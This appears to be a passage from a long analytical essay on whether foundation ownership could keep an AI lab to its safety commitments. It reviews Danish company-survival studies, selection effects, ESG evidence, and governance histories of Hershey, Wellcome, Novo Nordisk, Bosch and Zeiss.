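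Defenders of foundation ownership mostly accept that law is needed, but reply that it may come late or be weak. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves expect regulators to struggle because they know less than the labs, companies can move abroad, and governments may want powerful AI for their armed forces. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, most states are also wary of regulating aggressively for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Until strong rules exist, somebody inside the lab has to decide whether to hold a model back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI developers, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

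Law and ownership can also support each other. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could offer lighter regulation or public contracts to labs with stronger governance, or even allow only such labs to develop AI. Regulators might also appoint one or two of a lab's directors. Favouring well-governed labs would reduce the advantage of less careful competitors, at least within one country, but it would make sense only if the favoured structure discouraged dangerous decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that the structure might instead lull regulators into "a false sense of security".

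### Where the two sides disagree

Foundation-owned companies could outlast others for reasons other than their ownership. A founder is more likely to give a foundation a profitable company in a stable industry than one close to bankruptcy, and the profitable company might have lasted under any owner. Defenders of foundation ownership need evidence that the foundation itself made a difference. Those who raise the money objection would add that the survival of a brewery funded by its own profits is weak evidence about a lab that has to keep raising billions.

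Both sides could agree that foundation ownership makes companies cautious about debt and acquisitions, but still disagree about whether it makes them cautious about harm that falls mainly on people outside the company.

Defenders also expect charters and regulators to keep a foundation's board to the foundation's original purpose. Fama and Jensen's theory gives reason to expect the board to drift from that purpose when nobody outside it has both the power and the motive to object. The records of old foundations can be used to test whether this happens.

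A foundation may keep its right to choose every director but never dare to use it against the investors funding the next model. Counting votes before and after each funding round is therefore not enough to show whether the foundation has kept control. Sceptics would have to show that investors won changes to the lab's conduct or to the foundation's powers. Defenders would need cases in which a foundation refused investors something important and the company still raised the money.

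The two sides also disagree about who pushes a lab to drop its safety commitments. A foundation can take the votes away from shareholders and replace executives who ignore the mission, but it has much less power over researchers who can leave, and almost none over a rival lab.

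## Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Foundation-owned companies do last longer in Denmark. Thomsen and colleagues argued that foundation ownership commits a company to the long term, and they tested the idea on Danish company records from 2003 to 2012. Foundation-owned companies closed or merged less often than others, carried less debt and had more stable ownership. It is much harder to tell whether foundation ownership caused these differences.

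### Ten years of company records

The study took industrial foundations from the official Danish register and used an accounting database to find the companies they controlled. It left out foundations whose main work was charitable or linked to government, as well as financial companies and very small ones. It then compared the remaining 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other limited companies.

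The average foundation-owned company had 817 employees, while the average company in the comparison group had 38. Foundation ownership was still more common among large companies in 2023, when foundations controlled 14.4% of private Danish companies with more than 500 full-time staff but only 0.2% of those with fewer than 10, according to an article published by the Carlsberg Foundation. Large companies tend to fail less often whoever owns them, so Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability and industry. They also ran separate comparisons with large companies and with family companies, defined as those in which a family held at least 5%.

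Before any adjustment, 1.5% of foundation-owned companies closed or were merged into another company in an average year, compared with 2.8% of other companies. At those rates, about 14% of foundation-owned companies and 25% of the others would be gone after ten years. Equity, the part of a company's assets financed by its owners rather than its lenders, averaged 52% of assets in foundation-owned companies and 42% in the others.

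The table gives the adjusted differences between foundation-owned companies and each comparison group.

| Measure | All other companies | Large companies | Family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly odds of closing or merging | 36% lower | 58% lower | 29% lower (not significant) |
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Manager exits per company per year | 0.070 fewer | 0.077 fewer | 0.027 fewer (weak evidence) |
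| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Long-termism index, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |

The long-termism index combines nine accounting measures of how a company invests, treats its workforce and finances itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46. This small gap comes mostly from the financing measures, such as cash reserves and long-dated debt. The employment measures showed no significant difference, and foundation-owned companies scored lower on investment than other large companies. One of the three investment measures is crude because it records only whether a company reports any research spending, which many unlisted companies don't. Still, the index mainly shows that foundation-owned companies manage their finances cautiously, which is narrower than planning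 for the distant future.

Foundation-owned companies lost more managers than other companies, 0.13 a year against 0.07, but they also had more managers. Once Thomsen and colleagues allowed for that, exits were less common at foundation-owned companies. After a year in which a company lost money, however, exits rose much more sharply at foundation-owned companies than elsewhere, and they lost about 0.07 more managers a year than family companies did. Among large companies, this extra reaction was not significant. The records do not show who resigned and who was fired, but Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives, while a foundation's board can act quickly.

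This is some evidence against the worry that a board with no owners above it will fail to hold managers to account. It is less comforting for an AI lab, because a lab that holds back a model for six months may well report a loss that year, and these boards seem to have been least patient after losses.

### How to read the survival curve

Thomsen and colleagues used a Kaplan-Meier curve to estimate how long companies last. The curve shows the share of companies that reach each age, and the method can include companies that are still open, whose final age is unknown.

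Suppose researchers follow 100 companies through their first year, and 10 close. Of the 90 still open, only 60 are old enough to follow through a second year, and 3 of those close. The estimated chance of surviving the first year is 90%, and the chance of then surviving the second is 95%, so the chance of surviving both is 85.5%. Companies that are still open count for as long as researchers can follow them, and are then left out of the calculation rather than counted as failures. Repeating this for every age produces a curve that starts at 100% and falls.

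In the Danish data, 30% of foundation-owned companies survived past age 40, compared with 10% of other companies. The relative gap kept widening after that. Among companies that had reached age 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones were gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the others.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the yearly rates. If 80% of companies close between the ages of 30 and 60, about 5% close each year, nearly twice the 2.8% average for companies of all ages. It would be odd if established companies closed so much faster than new ones. The curve also doesn't adjust for size, so it compares large foundation-owned companies with other companies that are mostly small. The adjusted yearly closure rates in the table are more reliable, and they suggest that foundation-owned companies do last longer, but by less than the curve shows.

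A company counts as dead on this curve if it stops filing accounts and the register later marks it as inactive, whether the cause was bankruptcy or a friendly merger. But if a foundation sold its company to a competitor that kept it running as a subsidiary, the company would count as a survivor because it would still file accounts.

### Where "five times longer" comes from

A much stronger claim has circulated since Copenhagen Business School (CBS) issued a press release about the research project. *Industrial foundations live forever* (CBS, 2015) says that Danish industrial foundations "live five times longer than other companies". The figures below that headline are for the companies that foundations own, of which 60% reach the age of 50 and 20% reach 100, against 10% and 3% of comparable companies. Foundation-owned companies are therefore about six times as likely to reach 50 and seven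 times as likely to reach 100, but these ratios don't measure how much longer they live.

The "five" most likely comes from *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), a working draft of the same study. It estimates that a quarter of foundation-owned companies had gone by the age of 34, compared with 7 for other companies, a ratio of 4.9. The draft's other comparisons give smaller ratios. Half of the companies had gone by 66 and 16 respectively, a ratio of about four, and the average lifespans were 70 and 23 years, a ratio of about three. Selection also distorts the 4.9 ratio most, because hardly any company belongs to a foundation at the age of seven.

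In the draft, 60% of foundation-owned companies survived beyond 40 years, compared with 30% in the final article. The figure for other companies was 10% in both. The draft and the article used somewhat different samples and periods, but the article does not explain the change. The phrase "five times longer" does not appear in the article, where foundation-owned companies were about three times as likely as others to survive beyond 40 years.

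The press release also reported that foundations' ownership was 4.5 times as stable as that of comparable companies. This matches a measure in the draft that divides an owner's average stake by how much the stake varies. An owner with 80% of a company scores four times as high as an owner with 20%, even if both stakes move by the same amount. Børsting and colleagues also compared the movement alone, matching foundation-owned companies with similar ones, and found a difference too small to rule out chance. The yearly probability that the largest owner's stake would shrink was 5% for foundations and 6% for the matched owners. They distrusted some of the matches because Denmark has few companies that closely resemble its big foundation-owned ones. The final article adjusted for company characteristics instead of matching, and found that foundations' stakes were steadier.

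### Whether the foundations made the difference

Founders seldom start a company under foundation ownership. They typically build it for about 30 years, then donate their shares to a foundation or leave them to one in their will. As Thomsen and colleagues point out, companies that failed in those decades never had the chance to become foundation-owned.

Foundation-owned companies can seem to last longer even if foundation ownership has no effect. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, and each has a 3% chance of closing in any year, whoever owns it. After 30 years about 401 remain, and the founders of 40 of them donate their shares to foundations. Ten years later about 74% of the foundation-owned companies are still open, compared with only 28% of the 960 that never had a foundation. The foundation-owned companies seem more than two and a half times as likely to reach 40, but only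 because they had all survived 30 years before their founders donated the shares.

Starting the comparison at age 30 removes much of this distortion, and a large gap in survival remains. Some distortion is left because some families wait until the second generation to set up a foundation. Børsting and colleagues proposed a better test, which would follow companies from the date of the donation and compare them with others of the same age. The Center for Corporate Governance's *Research Papers*, the Copenhagen group's list of its work up to 2025, includes no later paper with survival in its title.

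Even that test would leave a problem, because the founders who choose foundations are unusual. *Stiftungsunternehmen in Deutschland* (Habersack, 2021) reports a German survey of family companies in which the most important motive for creating a foundation was to preserve the company for the long term. A founder with that aim has probably run the company cautiously for years and may have picked managers who share the aim. The company might have lasted just as long if a like-minded family had owned it.

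The comparison with family companies gives this suspicion some support. Foundation-owned companies still had 29% lower odds of closing or merging than family companies, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a 55% reduction to a 14% increase. The study therefore can't show that foundations keep companies alive better than families do, or that the two are equal. For an AI lab, the comparison with investor-owned companies matters more, since no founding family is likely to finance a frontier lab alone. But most of the companies outside the family group were also small and unlisted, so they are a poor stand-in for a lab owned by large investors.

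In a related result, listed companies under foundation control are more profitable, and Schröder and Thomsen argue that foundation control is the cause. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder could predict a company's fortunes that far ahead. Unusually high profits also tend to fade within about five years, so an early advantage should have worn off. This is a reasonable answer to the idea that founders donate companies at their peak, but a weaker one where the advantage is a cautious culture or a well-protected market, which can last for decades. The 44-year average also leaves out foundations that sold their companies and companies that failed.

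In their article, Thomsen and colleagues call selection effects "very likely" and leave open which way the causation runs. In his 2026 review, Thomsen still thought selection probably played a part. Foundation ownership probably helps a company stay independent, if only because nobody can buy it without the foundation's consent, but it is unknown how many years this adds to the company's life.

### Evidence from other countries

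Studies outside Denmark have mostly measured how well companies withstand trouble, not how long they last. Schröder and Thomsen compared listed foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries, using data from more than 40 countries between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies were an average of 68 years old, compared with 51 for the others, but we would expect this difference if founders donate mature companies.

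The 2008 financial crisis offers a better test, because it hit companies whose owners had been in place for years. Schröder and Thomsen measured Tobin's q, the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the value of its assets. Relative to the years before the crisis, Tobin's q in 2009 and 2010 rose by 0.38 more at foundation-owned companies than at matched ones, a substantial difference given that the usual level was about 1.5. The foundation-owned companies also seem to have cut fewer jobs, but the statistical evidence is weak.

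Credit assessments also suggest that foundation-controlled companies are less likely to fail. Buchanan and Kaya (2024), in *Foundation Ownership and Creditor Governance*, studied 411 listed companies, 137 of them controlled by foundations. The foundation-controlled companies had an average modelled probability of default of 1.08%, compared with 1.69% for companies of similar size and industry. Among the few companies with a Standard & Poor's credit rating, those controlled by foundations rated about two notches higher, and the gap widened during the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. These measures are forecasts rather than counts of actual failures. The study also did not match companies by country. About 42% of the foundation-controlled companies were Nordic, compared with 8% of the others, so part of the gap may come from doing business in Denmark or Sweden.

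The German evidence is more mixed. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compares foundation-owned companies with similar family companies and finds that the foundation-owned ones financed themselves more conservatively, as in Denmark. But their financial performance was somewhat weak, and they hired and fired at about the same rate as the family companies, which is some evidence against the idea that a foundation owner protects jobs.

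Family companies are resilient too. In *Listed Family Firms and Financial Distress*, Brinkmann and Rapp examined 18,147 listed companies in 35 wealthy countries from 2011 to 2023 and found that family-owned ones were less likely to run into financial distress, especially in recessions. Low debt seems to explain part of this. If it also explains much of the resilience of foundation-owned companies, a company with little debt could get a similar benefit under any owner.

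Foundations can last forever, but in Sweden they became less common as controlling owners of large listed companies once their tax advantages had gone. They had been important in that role since the period between the world wars. According to *The rise and decline of industrial foundations as controlling owners* (Henrekson, Johansson and Stenkula, 2020), wealthy individuals took it over in the 1990s, largely because of tax changes. Sweden reformed its tax system in 1990–91, ended the wealth tax for controlling owners in 1997 and abolished inheritance tax in 2004, which made it much cheaper to own a company directly. The decline does not prove that foundations sold their companies, since newly listed companies with other owners would also have reduced the foundations' share.

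### A company can outlive its mission

A survival curve would be a perverse measure of success for an AI lab. A lab that dropped its safety commitments, released a dangerous model and prospered would count as a survivor, while one that refused to release the model, ran out of money and closed would count as a death, even though its foundation had done its job.

For many Danish foundations, keeping the company alive is much closer to following the charter. In a sample of 119 charters, Børsting and colleagues found that 68% told the foundation to act in the company's interest. The long lives of these companies are therefore modest evidence that foundation boards follow their charters, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a safety mission into one. But this instruction is easy to follow, since it seldom conflicts with the foundation's income. Survival rates can't show whether boards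 stay loyal to a purpose that does conflict with it, which would have to be learned from the history of the charters themselves.

The Danish companies also needed investors far less. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership does not suit every company, because it requires a solid base of equity and enough cash flow to fund much of the company's growth. Thomsen names limited access to new equity as the model's main weakness, and reports that sales grow more slowly at foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland than at other companies. The steady ownership in the records comes from companies that rarely had to raise money from investors, so it cannot show whether a foundation would keep control of a company that had to raise money every year.

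## Do foundation-owned companies take fewer risks?

Foundation-owned companies tend to be careful with their own money, but safety commitments are about harm to other people. A company can be cautious about one risk and reckless about the other, as when a chemical company with no debt poisons a river.

The two risks overlap when harm to others leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. The overlap shrinks as the harm grows, because the owners' losses are limited, as in the earlier example of the $1 trillion lab.

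Most research covers financial risk, because company accounts record profits and debts. Nobody keeps a similar record of the disasters that companies nearly caused.

### Steadier profits and slower growth

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) uses data on the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. Foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable as the others, and their returns varied less from year to year. These companies tended to be in fields that need a lot of capital and research.

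Low debt explains some of this steadiness. A company might earn 8% on its assets in a good year and 1% in a bad one. With no debt, its owners earn those same returns on their money. If the company borrows half its funding at 4% interest, they earn 12% in the good year and lose 2% in the bad one. An owner who avoids debt gives up some profit in good years for protection in bad ones.

Shareholders don't seem to have suffered from foundation ownership. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Do Companies Need Owners?*, studied 171 companies listed in Copenhagen from 1996 to 1999, of which foundations controlled 20. One of their measures was Jensen's alpha, the return on a share beyond what its exposure to market swings would predict. If a safe bond pays 4%, the stock market returns 10%, and a share moves half as much as the market, investors would expect the share to return 7%. A return of 8% would therefore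 give an alpha of one percentage point. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the rest on this and other measures, although a study of only 20 such companies over four years could easily miss a modest difference.

Later Danish research by Børsting and others covered smaller companies too. According to Thomsen's 2018 review, they found that sales at foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, compared with 6.7% at other companies. The foundation-owned companies also had steadier earnings, and their risk-adjusted returns were no different from other companies'. Thomsen suggests that they grow more slowly partly because foundations dislike borrowing to buy other companies or issuing shares that would weaken their control.

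German studies find similar caution but less favorable results on profit. Thomsen reports that Herrmann and Franke (2002) found slightly higher profitability at foundation-owned companies, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for other factors. Draheim and Franke (2014) found a significantly lower return on equity, which we would expect in ordinary years from the debt example.

Schröder and Thomsen studied 296 listed companies and found that the foundation-owned ones invested more than the others. Their yearly capital spending was higher by 1.1% of assets, against an average of 7.6% for the whole sample. These companies also earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets. When they announced acquisitions, their share prices beat the market by 1.4% over the surrounding eleven days, compared with 0.7% for other buyers. Schröder and Thomsen think foundation-owned companies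 may be choosier about acquisitions, because paying in shares weakens the foundation's control and paying in cash uses up reserves.

Lenders benefit from this caution. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024), Buchanan and Kaya report that foundation-controlled companies pay lower interest rates on bank loans. But a bank only needs to know whether it will be repaid, and a lab could reliably repay its loans and still release a dangerous model.

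It is also unclear how much of the caution comes from the foundation. A 2015 study by Kuhn and Thomsen, which the review also covers, compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that didn't, and found no significant effect on performance. Eldar and Ørberg point out that many foundations own strong consumer brands or makers of patented drugs, which bring in steady income anyway. They argue that a foundation that relies on a company for grant money wants that income to hold up in bad years, when other investments and donations may fall.

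### Novo Nordisk's long bet on GLP-1

Novo Nordisk was controlled by a foundation when it made one of the drug industry's most successful research bets, on GLP-1. This gut hormone helps the body release insulin and reduces appetite, but it breaks down within minutes. Pfizer backed early work on a GLP-1 drug and gave up around 1990. Novo Nordisk's scientists carried on, and eventually made a version that lasted much longer by attaching a fatty acid that binds to a protein in the blood.

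European regulators approved their first GLP-1 drug, liraglutide, in 2009. Roche abandoned a competing drug soon afterwards, when patients in trials suffered nausea and allergic reactions. American regulators approved Novo Nordisk's next GLP-1 drug, semaglutide, for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021. Semaglutide is the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy.

The foundation's main contribution was to keep the company independent. It held most of the votes, and by most accounts it turned down mergers while much of the industry consolidated. A buyer looking for savings might well have closed a slow research programme that Pfizer had already abandoned.

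But developing a GLP-1 drug did not require foundation ownership. Two investor-owned companies, Amylin and Eli Lilly, brought the first one to market in 2005. We remember Novo Nordisk's GLP-1 programme because it succeeded, but the company also dropped an inhaled insulin in 2008 after years of work.

The company's success attracted strong competitors, and Digital Journal's *Ozempic-maker Novo Nordisk slims down to 'Novo'* (2026) describes a fierce fight over obesity drugs. Novo Nordisk's chief executive had already left in May 2025, after the share price fell by more than 53%, according to Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025). A company that spends decades developing a drug may still replace its managers after a year or two of poor results.

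The GLP-1 story is a reason to doubt that foundation ownership would slow an AI lab down. The foundation's patience made the drugs possible, and similar patience at a lab could support years of work on more capable models, including approaches that other labs had abandoned. The law required Novo Nordisk to run clinical trials and win regulators' approval before selling the drugs, so its owner didn't have to decide whether they were safe enough. A lab's foundation may have to decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to release.

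### What sustainability scores measure

The best evidence on harm to others comes from ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Thomsen and Schröder compared listed companies in 28 countries and found that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than family-owned and investor-owned ones, according to Thomsen's summary in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*.

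The gap was widest in the environmental and social scores. Copenhagen Business School's *Research: Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* lists emissions, treatment of workers, human rights and product responsibility as particular strengths. Companies owned by charitable foundations tended to do better than those owned by family foundations. According to *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, foundation-owned companies also kept up their ESG work during the 2008 financial crisis and committed to larger cuts in emissions after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

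This is some evidence that foundation-owned companies treat outsiders better. The most encouraging part is that they keep up the work in a crisis, because that is when managers look for things to cut.

The comparison with investor-owned companies matters most for an AI lab, but it is less settled than the comparison with family companies. An earlier version of *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* found that foundation-owned companies scored higher than similar family companies but only "no worse" than investor-owned ones. Because ESG data were scarce, the study counted a company as foundation-owned if the foundation held at least 10% of the votes. Many of these foundations may have had too few votes to overrule other shareholders.

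The study doesn't show that the companies gave up profit to protect anyone, either. Copenhagen Business School's summary reports that their higher scores did not come at the expense of financial performance. Cutting energy use, for example, may both save a company money and raise its score, whereas a safety commitment matters most when keeping it is expensive.

ESG scores are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. They combine many items, often taken from what companies publish about themselves. Suppose a score is the average of 100 equally weighted items, one of which is whether a lab tests its models for dangerous abilities. The lab could stop testing and lose one point, then gain eight by improving its recycling, staff training and other policies. Its score would rise even though its business had become much more dangerous.

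In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked Volkswagen as the most sustainable carmaker. Days later, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests.

Counting actual disasters would tell us very little about whether foundation ownership reduces risk, because disasters are so rare. If 100 companies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, we would expect two disasters in 20 years. If foundation ownership halved the risk, we would expect one. But the chance of seeing exactly one disaster is 27% at the higher risk and 37% at the lower, so seeing one would be only weak evidence that the foundations had helped.

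### When foundation-owned companies broke the rules

The Volkswagen scandal also involved a foundation-owned company, Bosch. It supplied engine-control systems that Volkswagen and other carmakers used in cars with illegal emissions software. In 2017 Bosch agreed to pay $327.5 million to settle claims by American car owners and dealers, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it €90 million for negligent supervision.

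Bosch's charitable foundation had little power to intervene. Thomsen explains that it owns almost all of the company's equity but has no voting rights. A separate trust holds the votes, and its members have included serving and former Bosch executives, so the trust was close to the managers it was supposed to oversee.

The case of Novo Nordisk's GLP-1 drug liraglutide, sold as Victoza, is the nearest match to a broken safety commitment. American regulators had approved the drug on condition that the company warn doctors about a possible risk of a rare thyroid cancer. The US Justice Department alleged that sales staff had played down the warning. Novo Nordisk agreed in 2017 to pay about $58 million in a settlement that did not determine whether it was liable.

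In March 2023, the British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had sponsored weight-loss training for health professionals that promoted its drug Saxenda, without making its own role clear enough. The foundation took no publicly known action in either case, though it may have raised them in private. Government lawyers and the trade association publicly held the company to its obligations.

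At Danske Bank, a foundation-owned shareholder did act. Roughly €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the bank's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015. The bank's largest shareholder was A.P. Møller Holding, which held about a fifth of the shares and belongs to the A.P. Møller Foundation. After the scale of the scandal became public in 2018, the holding company called a shareholders' meeting and had the chairman replaced. A large shareholder can force a change at the top, but this one did so years after the suspicious money began to flow. A lab's foundation would have to act before a release, based on a warning that might turn out to be wrong.

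These cases show that foundation ownership doesn't guarantee that a company will obey safety rules, even when the rules are clear and the company is very profitable. They don't show that foundation-owned companies behave worse than others. Continental, a German supplier whose largest shareholder is a family, also paid a €100 million fine over diesel engines.

### A brake on spending, but probably not on releases

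If an AI lab behaved like these companies, we would expect it to spend more slowly than its rivals. It would borrow less for data centres, make fewer large acquisitions and pay for more of its research from its own revenue. It would not necessarily do less research, as Novo Nordisk shows. Slower spending might still have the side effect of delaying the most capable models, because training them takes so much computing power. But if the lab's foundation believed it had to keep up with rivals to have any influence, it might not slow spending at all.

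The evidence gives much less reason to expect slower releases. A foundation that depends on a lab's profits would want to avoid a disaster that destroyed the lab, but in the earlier example that wasn't enough to justify waiting. Holding a model back also reduces income now, while the disaster may never happen. For a foundation with grants to pay every year, financial caution could even be a reason to release early.

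A foundation whose charter put public safety first might decide differently. We can't tell from these studies how often it would, because hardly any of the companies in them have such an owner.

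## Do foundations keep to their founding purpose?

A founder's instructions are easy to follow when doing so also makes money. To judge whether a foundation's board would hold back a profitable AI model, we need cases in which the founding purpose conflicted with financial, political or competitive pressures.

Five well-known foundations have faced pressure to depart from their founding purpose. The foundations that owned Hershey, Wellcome and Novo Nordisk used their companies to fund charitable work, so they mainly risked nonprofit mission drift, a failure to pass the money on. The founding purposes of Zeiss and Mozilla also cover how the business behaves, so they could suffer the for-profit mission drift that threatens an AI lab.

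### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The American chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife, who had no children, set up a trust in 1909 to run a boarding school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania. In 1918 he gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million. The deed reserved the money for the school but did not require the trustees to keep the company, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008).

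By 2002 the trust held about a third of Hershey's shares, which carried 77% of the votes and made up more than half of the trust's wealth. Enron's collapse had made the trustees nervous about relying on one company. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises the state's charities, had reportedly urged them to diversify. On 25 July the Wall Street Journal revealed that they planned to sell control of Hershey.

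Hershey's workers and neighbours feared that a buyer would close the local factory. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. He conceded that the trust had too much money in one company, but argued that the public was the real beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the trustees could not use this one to harm the town. The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public by carrying out its own purpose, which in this case was the school. On 4 September a judge temporarily blocked the sale because it would probably lead to job losses.

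Two weeks later the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees rejected the offer by ten votes to seven. Ten trustees soon left the board, including all seven who had wanted to continue with the sale. Pennsylvania also passed a law that requires trustees to consider the local economy before such a sale and to prove that the sale is necessary if the attorney general challenges it. Hershey still announced layoffs and factory closures in 2007.

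Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* argues that the attorney general and the courts reversed the deed's meaning, and adds that Hershey had considered selling the company more than once. The argument about the deed seems right, because the trust kept its company largely for the sake of a town that the deed did not name as a beneficiary. An official with the power to enforce a charity's purpose can also use that power to promote a different purpose, and officials in a state that depends on an AI lab for jobs and taxes might be tempted to do so.

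The school is a better example of nonprofit mission drift than the failed sale. Later versions of the deed widened admissions, and in the 1970s they dropped the rules that had limited the school to white boys. But the trust's wealth grew much faster than the school. In 2005 the trust had $8.8 billion, more than all but five American university endowments, yet the school began that year with no more children than it had in 1963.

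### What it cost to keep Hershey

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of stopping the sale with an event study. This method compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement that investors would normally expect, given what the rest of the market did. They used the 100 trading days before the news to fit a simple equation:

expected return on Hershey = *a* + *b* × return on the market

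Here *a* is Hershey's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and *b* measures how strongly its shares follow the market. The "abnormal" return is the actual return minus the expected return, the part the news might explain.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Planned sale becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
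| 4 September | Judge blocks the sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Market learns that the trustees have given up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

Hershey's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, and the July jump was more than twenty times as large. Three other food companies also had unusually high returns on 25 July, so some unrelated news may have contributed to the rise. When Klick and Sitkoff allowed for this, the abnormal return was still 22.6%. They also repeated the calculation for 600 randomly chosen days, and the July rise and the fall on 18 September were still unusually large by comparison.

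Blocking the sale cost shareholders an estimated $2.7 billion. The trust bore about $850 million of this, roughly 15% of its value. The total depends on which share prices one compares. Wrigley's offer of about $89 a share implies some 140 million shares, so the share price's drop from $73.81 to $65 on 18 September alone erased about $1.2 billion.

We can't tell from share prices why investors welcomed the sale. They may have expected better managers, savings from a merger, or a buyer who would overpay. Klick and Sitkoff answer that, whatever the reason, the trustees gave up money that could have gone to the school. Their estimate also leaves out any harm a sale would have done to the town, because shareholders would not have borne it. Similarly, an event study of a lab that held back a dangerous model would measure investors' losses from the delay but leave out nearly all of the benefit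 to everyone else.

### Wellcome's trustees choose the charity

The Wellcome Trust's trustees also wanted to diversify, and nobody stopped them. When Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he left his drug company to the trust, whose purpose was to support medical research. Eldar and Ørberg explain that by the 1980s the company needed to reinvest its profits and compete abroad, while the trust wanted steady income for grants.

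The Wellcome Trust sold its shares in the drug company Wellcome in stages from 1986. In early 1995 its trustees agreed to sell the remaining stake of about 40% to Glaxo, even though Wellcome's directors were looking for another bidder. The directors and staff could protest but had no vote on the trust's board. Glaxo closed Wellcome's main British research site, in Beckenham, in 1995. British regulators and courts have allowed charities to sell companies despite earlier commitments to keep them.

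The trustees kept to the founding purpose, but doing the same would not protect a lab's safety mission. If the foundation that owned a lab also had a mandate to cure diseases, it could decide, as these trustees did, that the money would do more good elsewhere, and sell the lab.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has much less freedom to sell. Its first purpose under its *Articles of Association* is to provide "a stable basis" for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. Medical research and other good causes come after that. Its board must prevent any sale of the special shares that carry most of the foundation's votes in Novo Nordisk.

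As an exception, the charter lets the foundation give up control when a company issues shares or merges, if the board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board and the Danish foundation regulator must agree. Changing the foundation's purposes requires a unanimous board, so the board could give up control of the company more easily than it could change those purposes.

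Such an exception would be dangerous for an AI lab. Directors would use it when they believed the lab had to accept investors' terms or fall behind its rivals, which is when a mission lock matters most.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control forcefully in 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. It pressed the company's board to replace the chief executive sooner, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Then, when the directors proposed adding a few people with new skills to the board, the foundation wanted a much larger change, as it explained in October (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

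The foundation's holding company owned about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares in late 2024 but had 77% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk. The directors cited the foundation's majority when they agreed to call a shareholders' meeting, Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported. On 14 November 2025 the chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that shareholders had elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the foundation and used to run the company, as the new chair.

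A foundation can therefore remove a company's directors within weeks. This is good evidence that such owners are not always passive, but in this case the foundation wanted the company to move faster. Sørensen said that the old board had been slow to recognise changes in the American market and described the disagreement as "a matter of speed and scope" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). The foundation backed a new chief executive who planned to cut 11% of the workforce.

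All of this was consistent with the charter, which puts the health of the business first. An AI lab's foundation with a similar charter might fire directors for releasing models too slowly.

The change also left Sørensen chairing both boards, which weakens the separation that Hansmann and Thomsen linked to better results. He intends to stay for two or three years. According to BioSpace, he told investors that the foundation did not want this kind of governance in future.

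### Zeiss and the founder who wrote rules for the business

The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung) in Jena, Germany, in 1889. Two years later it became the sole owner of the Zeiss optical company. Abbe's 1896 statute gave workers rights, including paid holidays and pensions, that became standard in German law only decades later, according to Cambridge Network's *125 years of the Carl Zeiss Foundation*. The statute also limited managers' pay to ten times that of the average worker.

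Abbe's rules resemble a safety commitment because they made the company spend money to benefit people other than its owner. The rules also lasted through upheavals. In 1948 the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany seized the foundation's companies in Jena, and the foundation started again in the west, according to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung.

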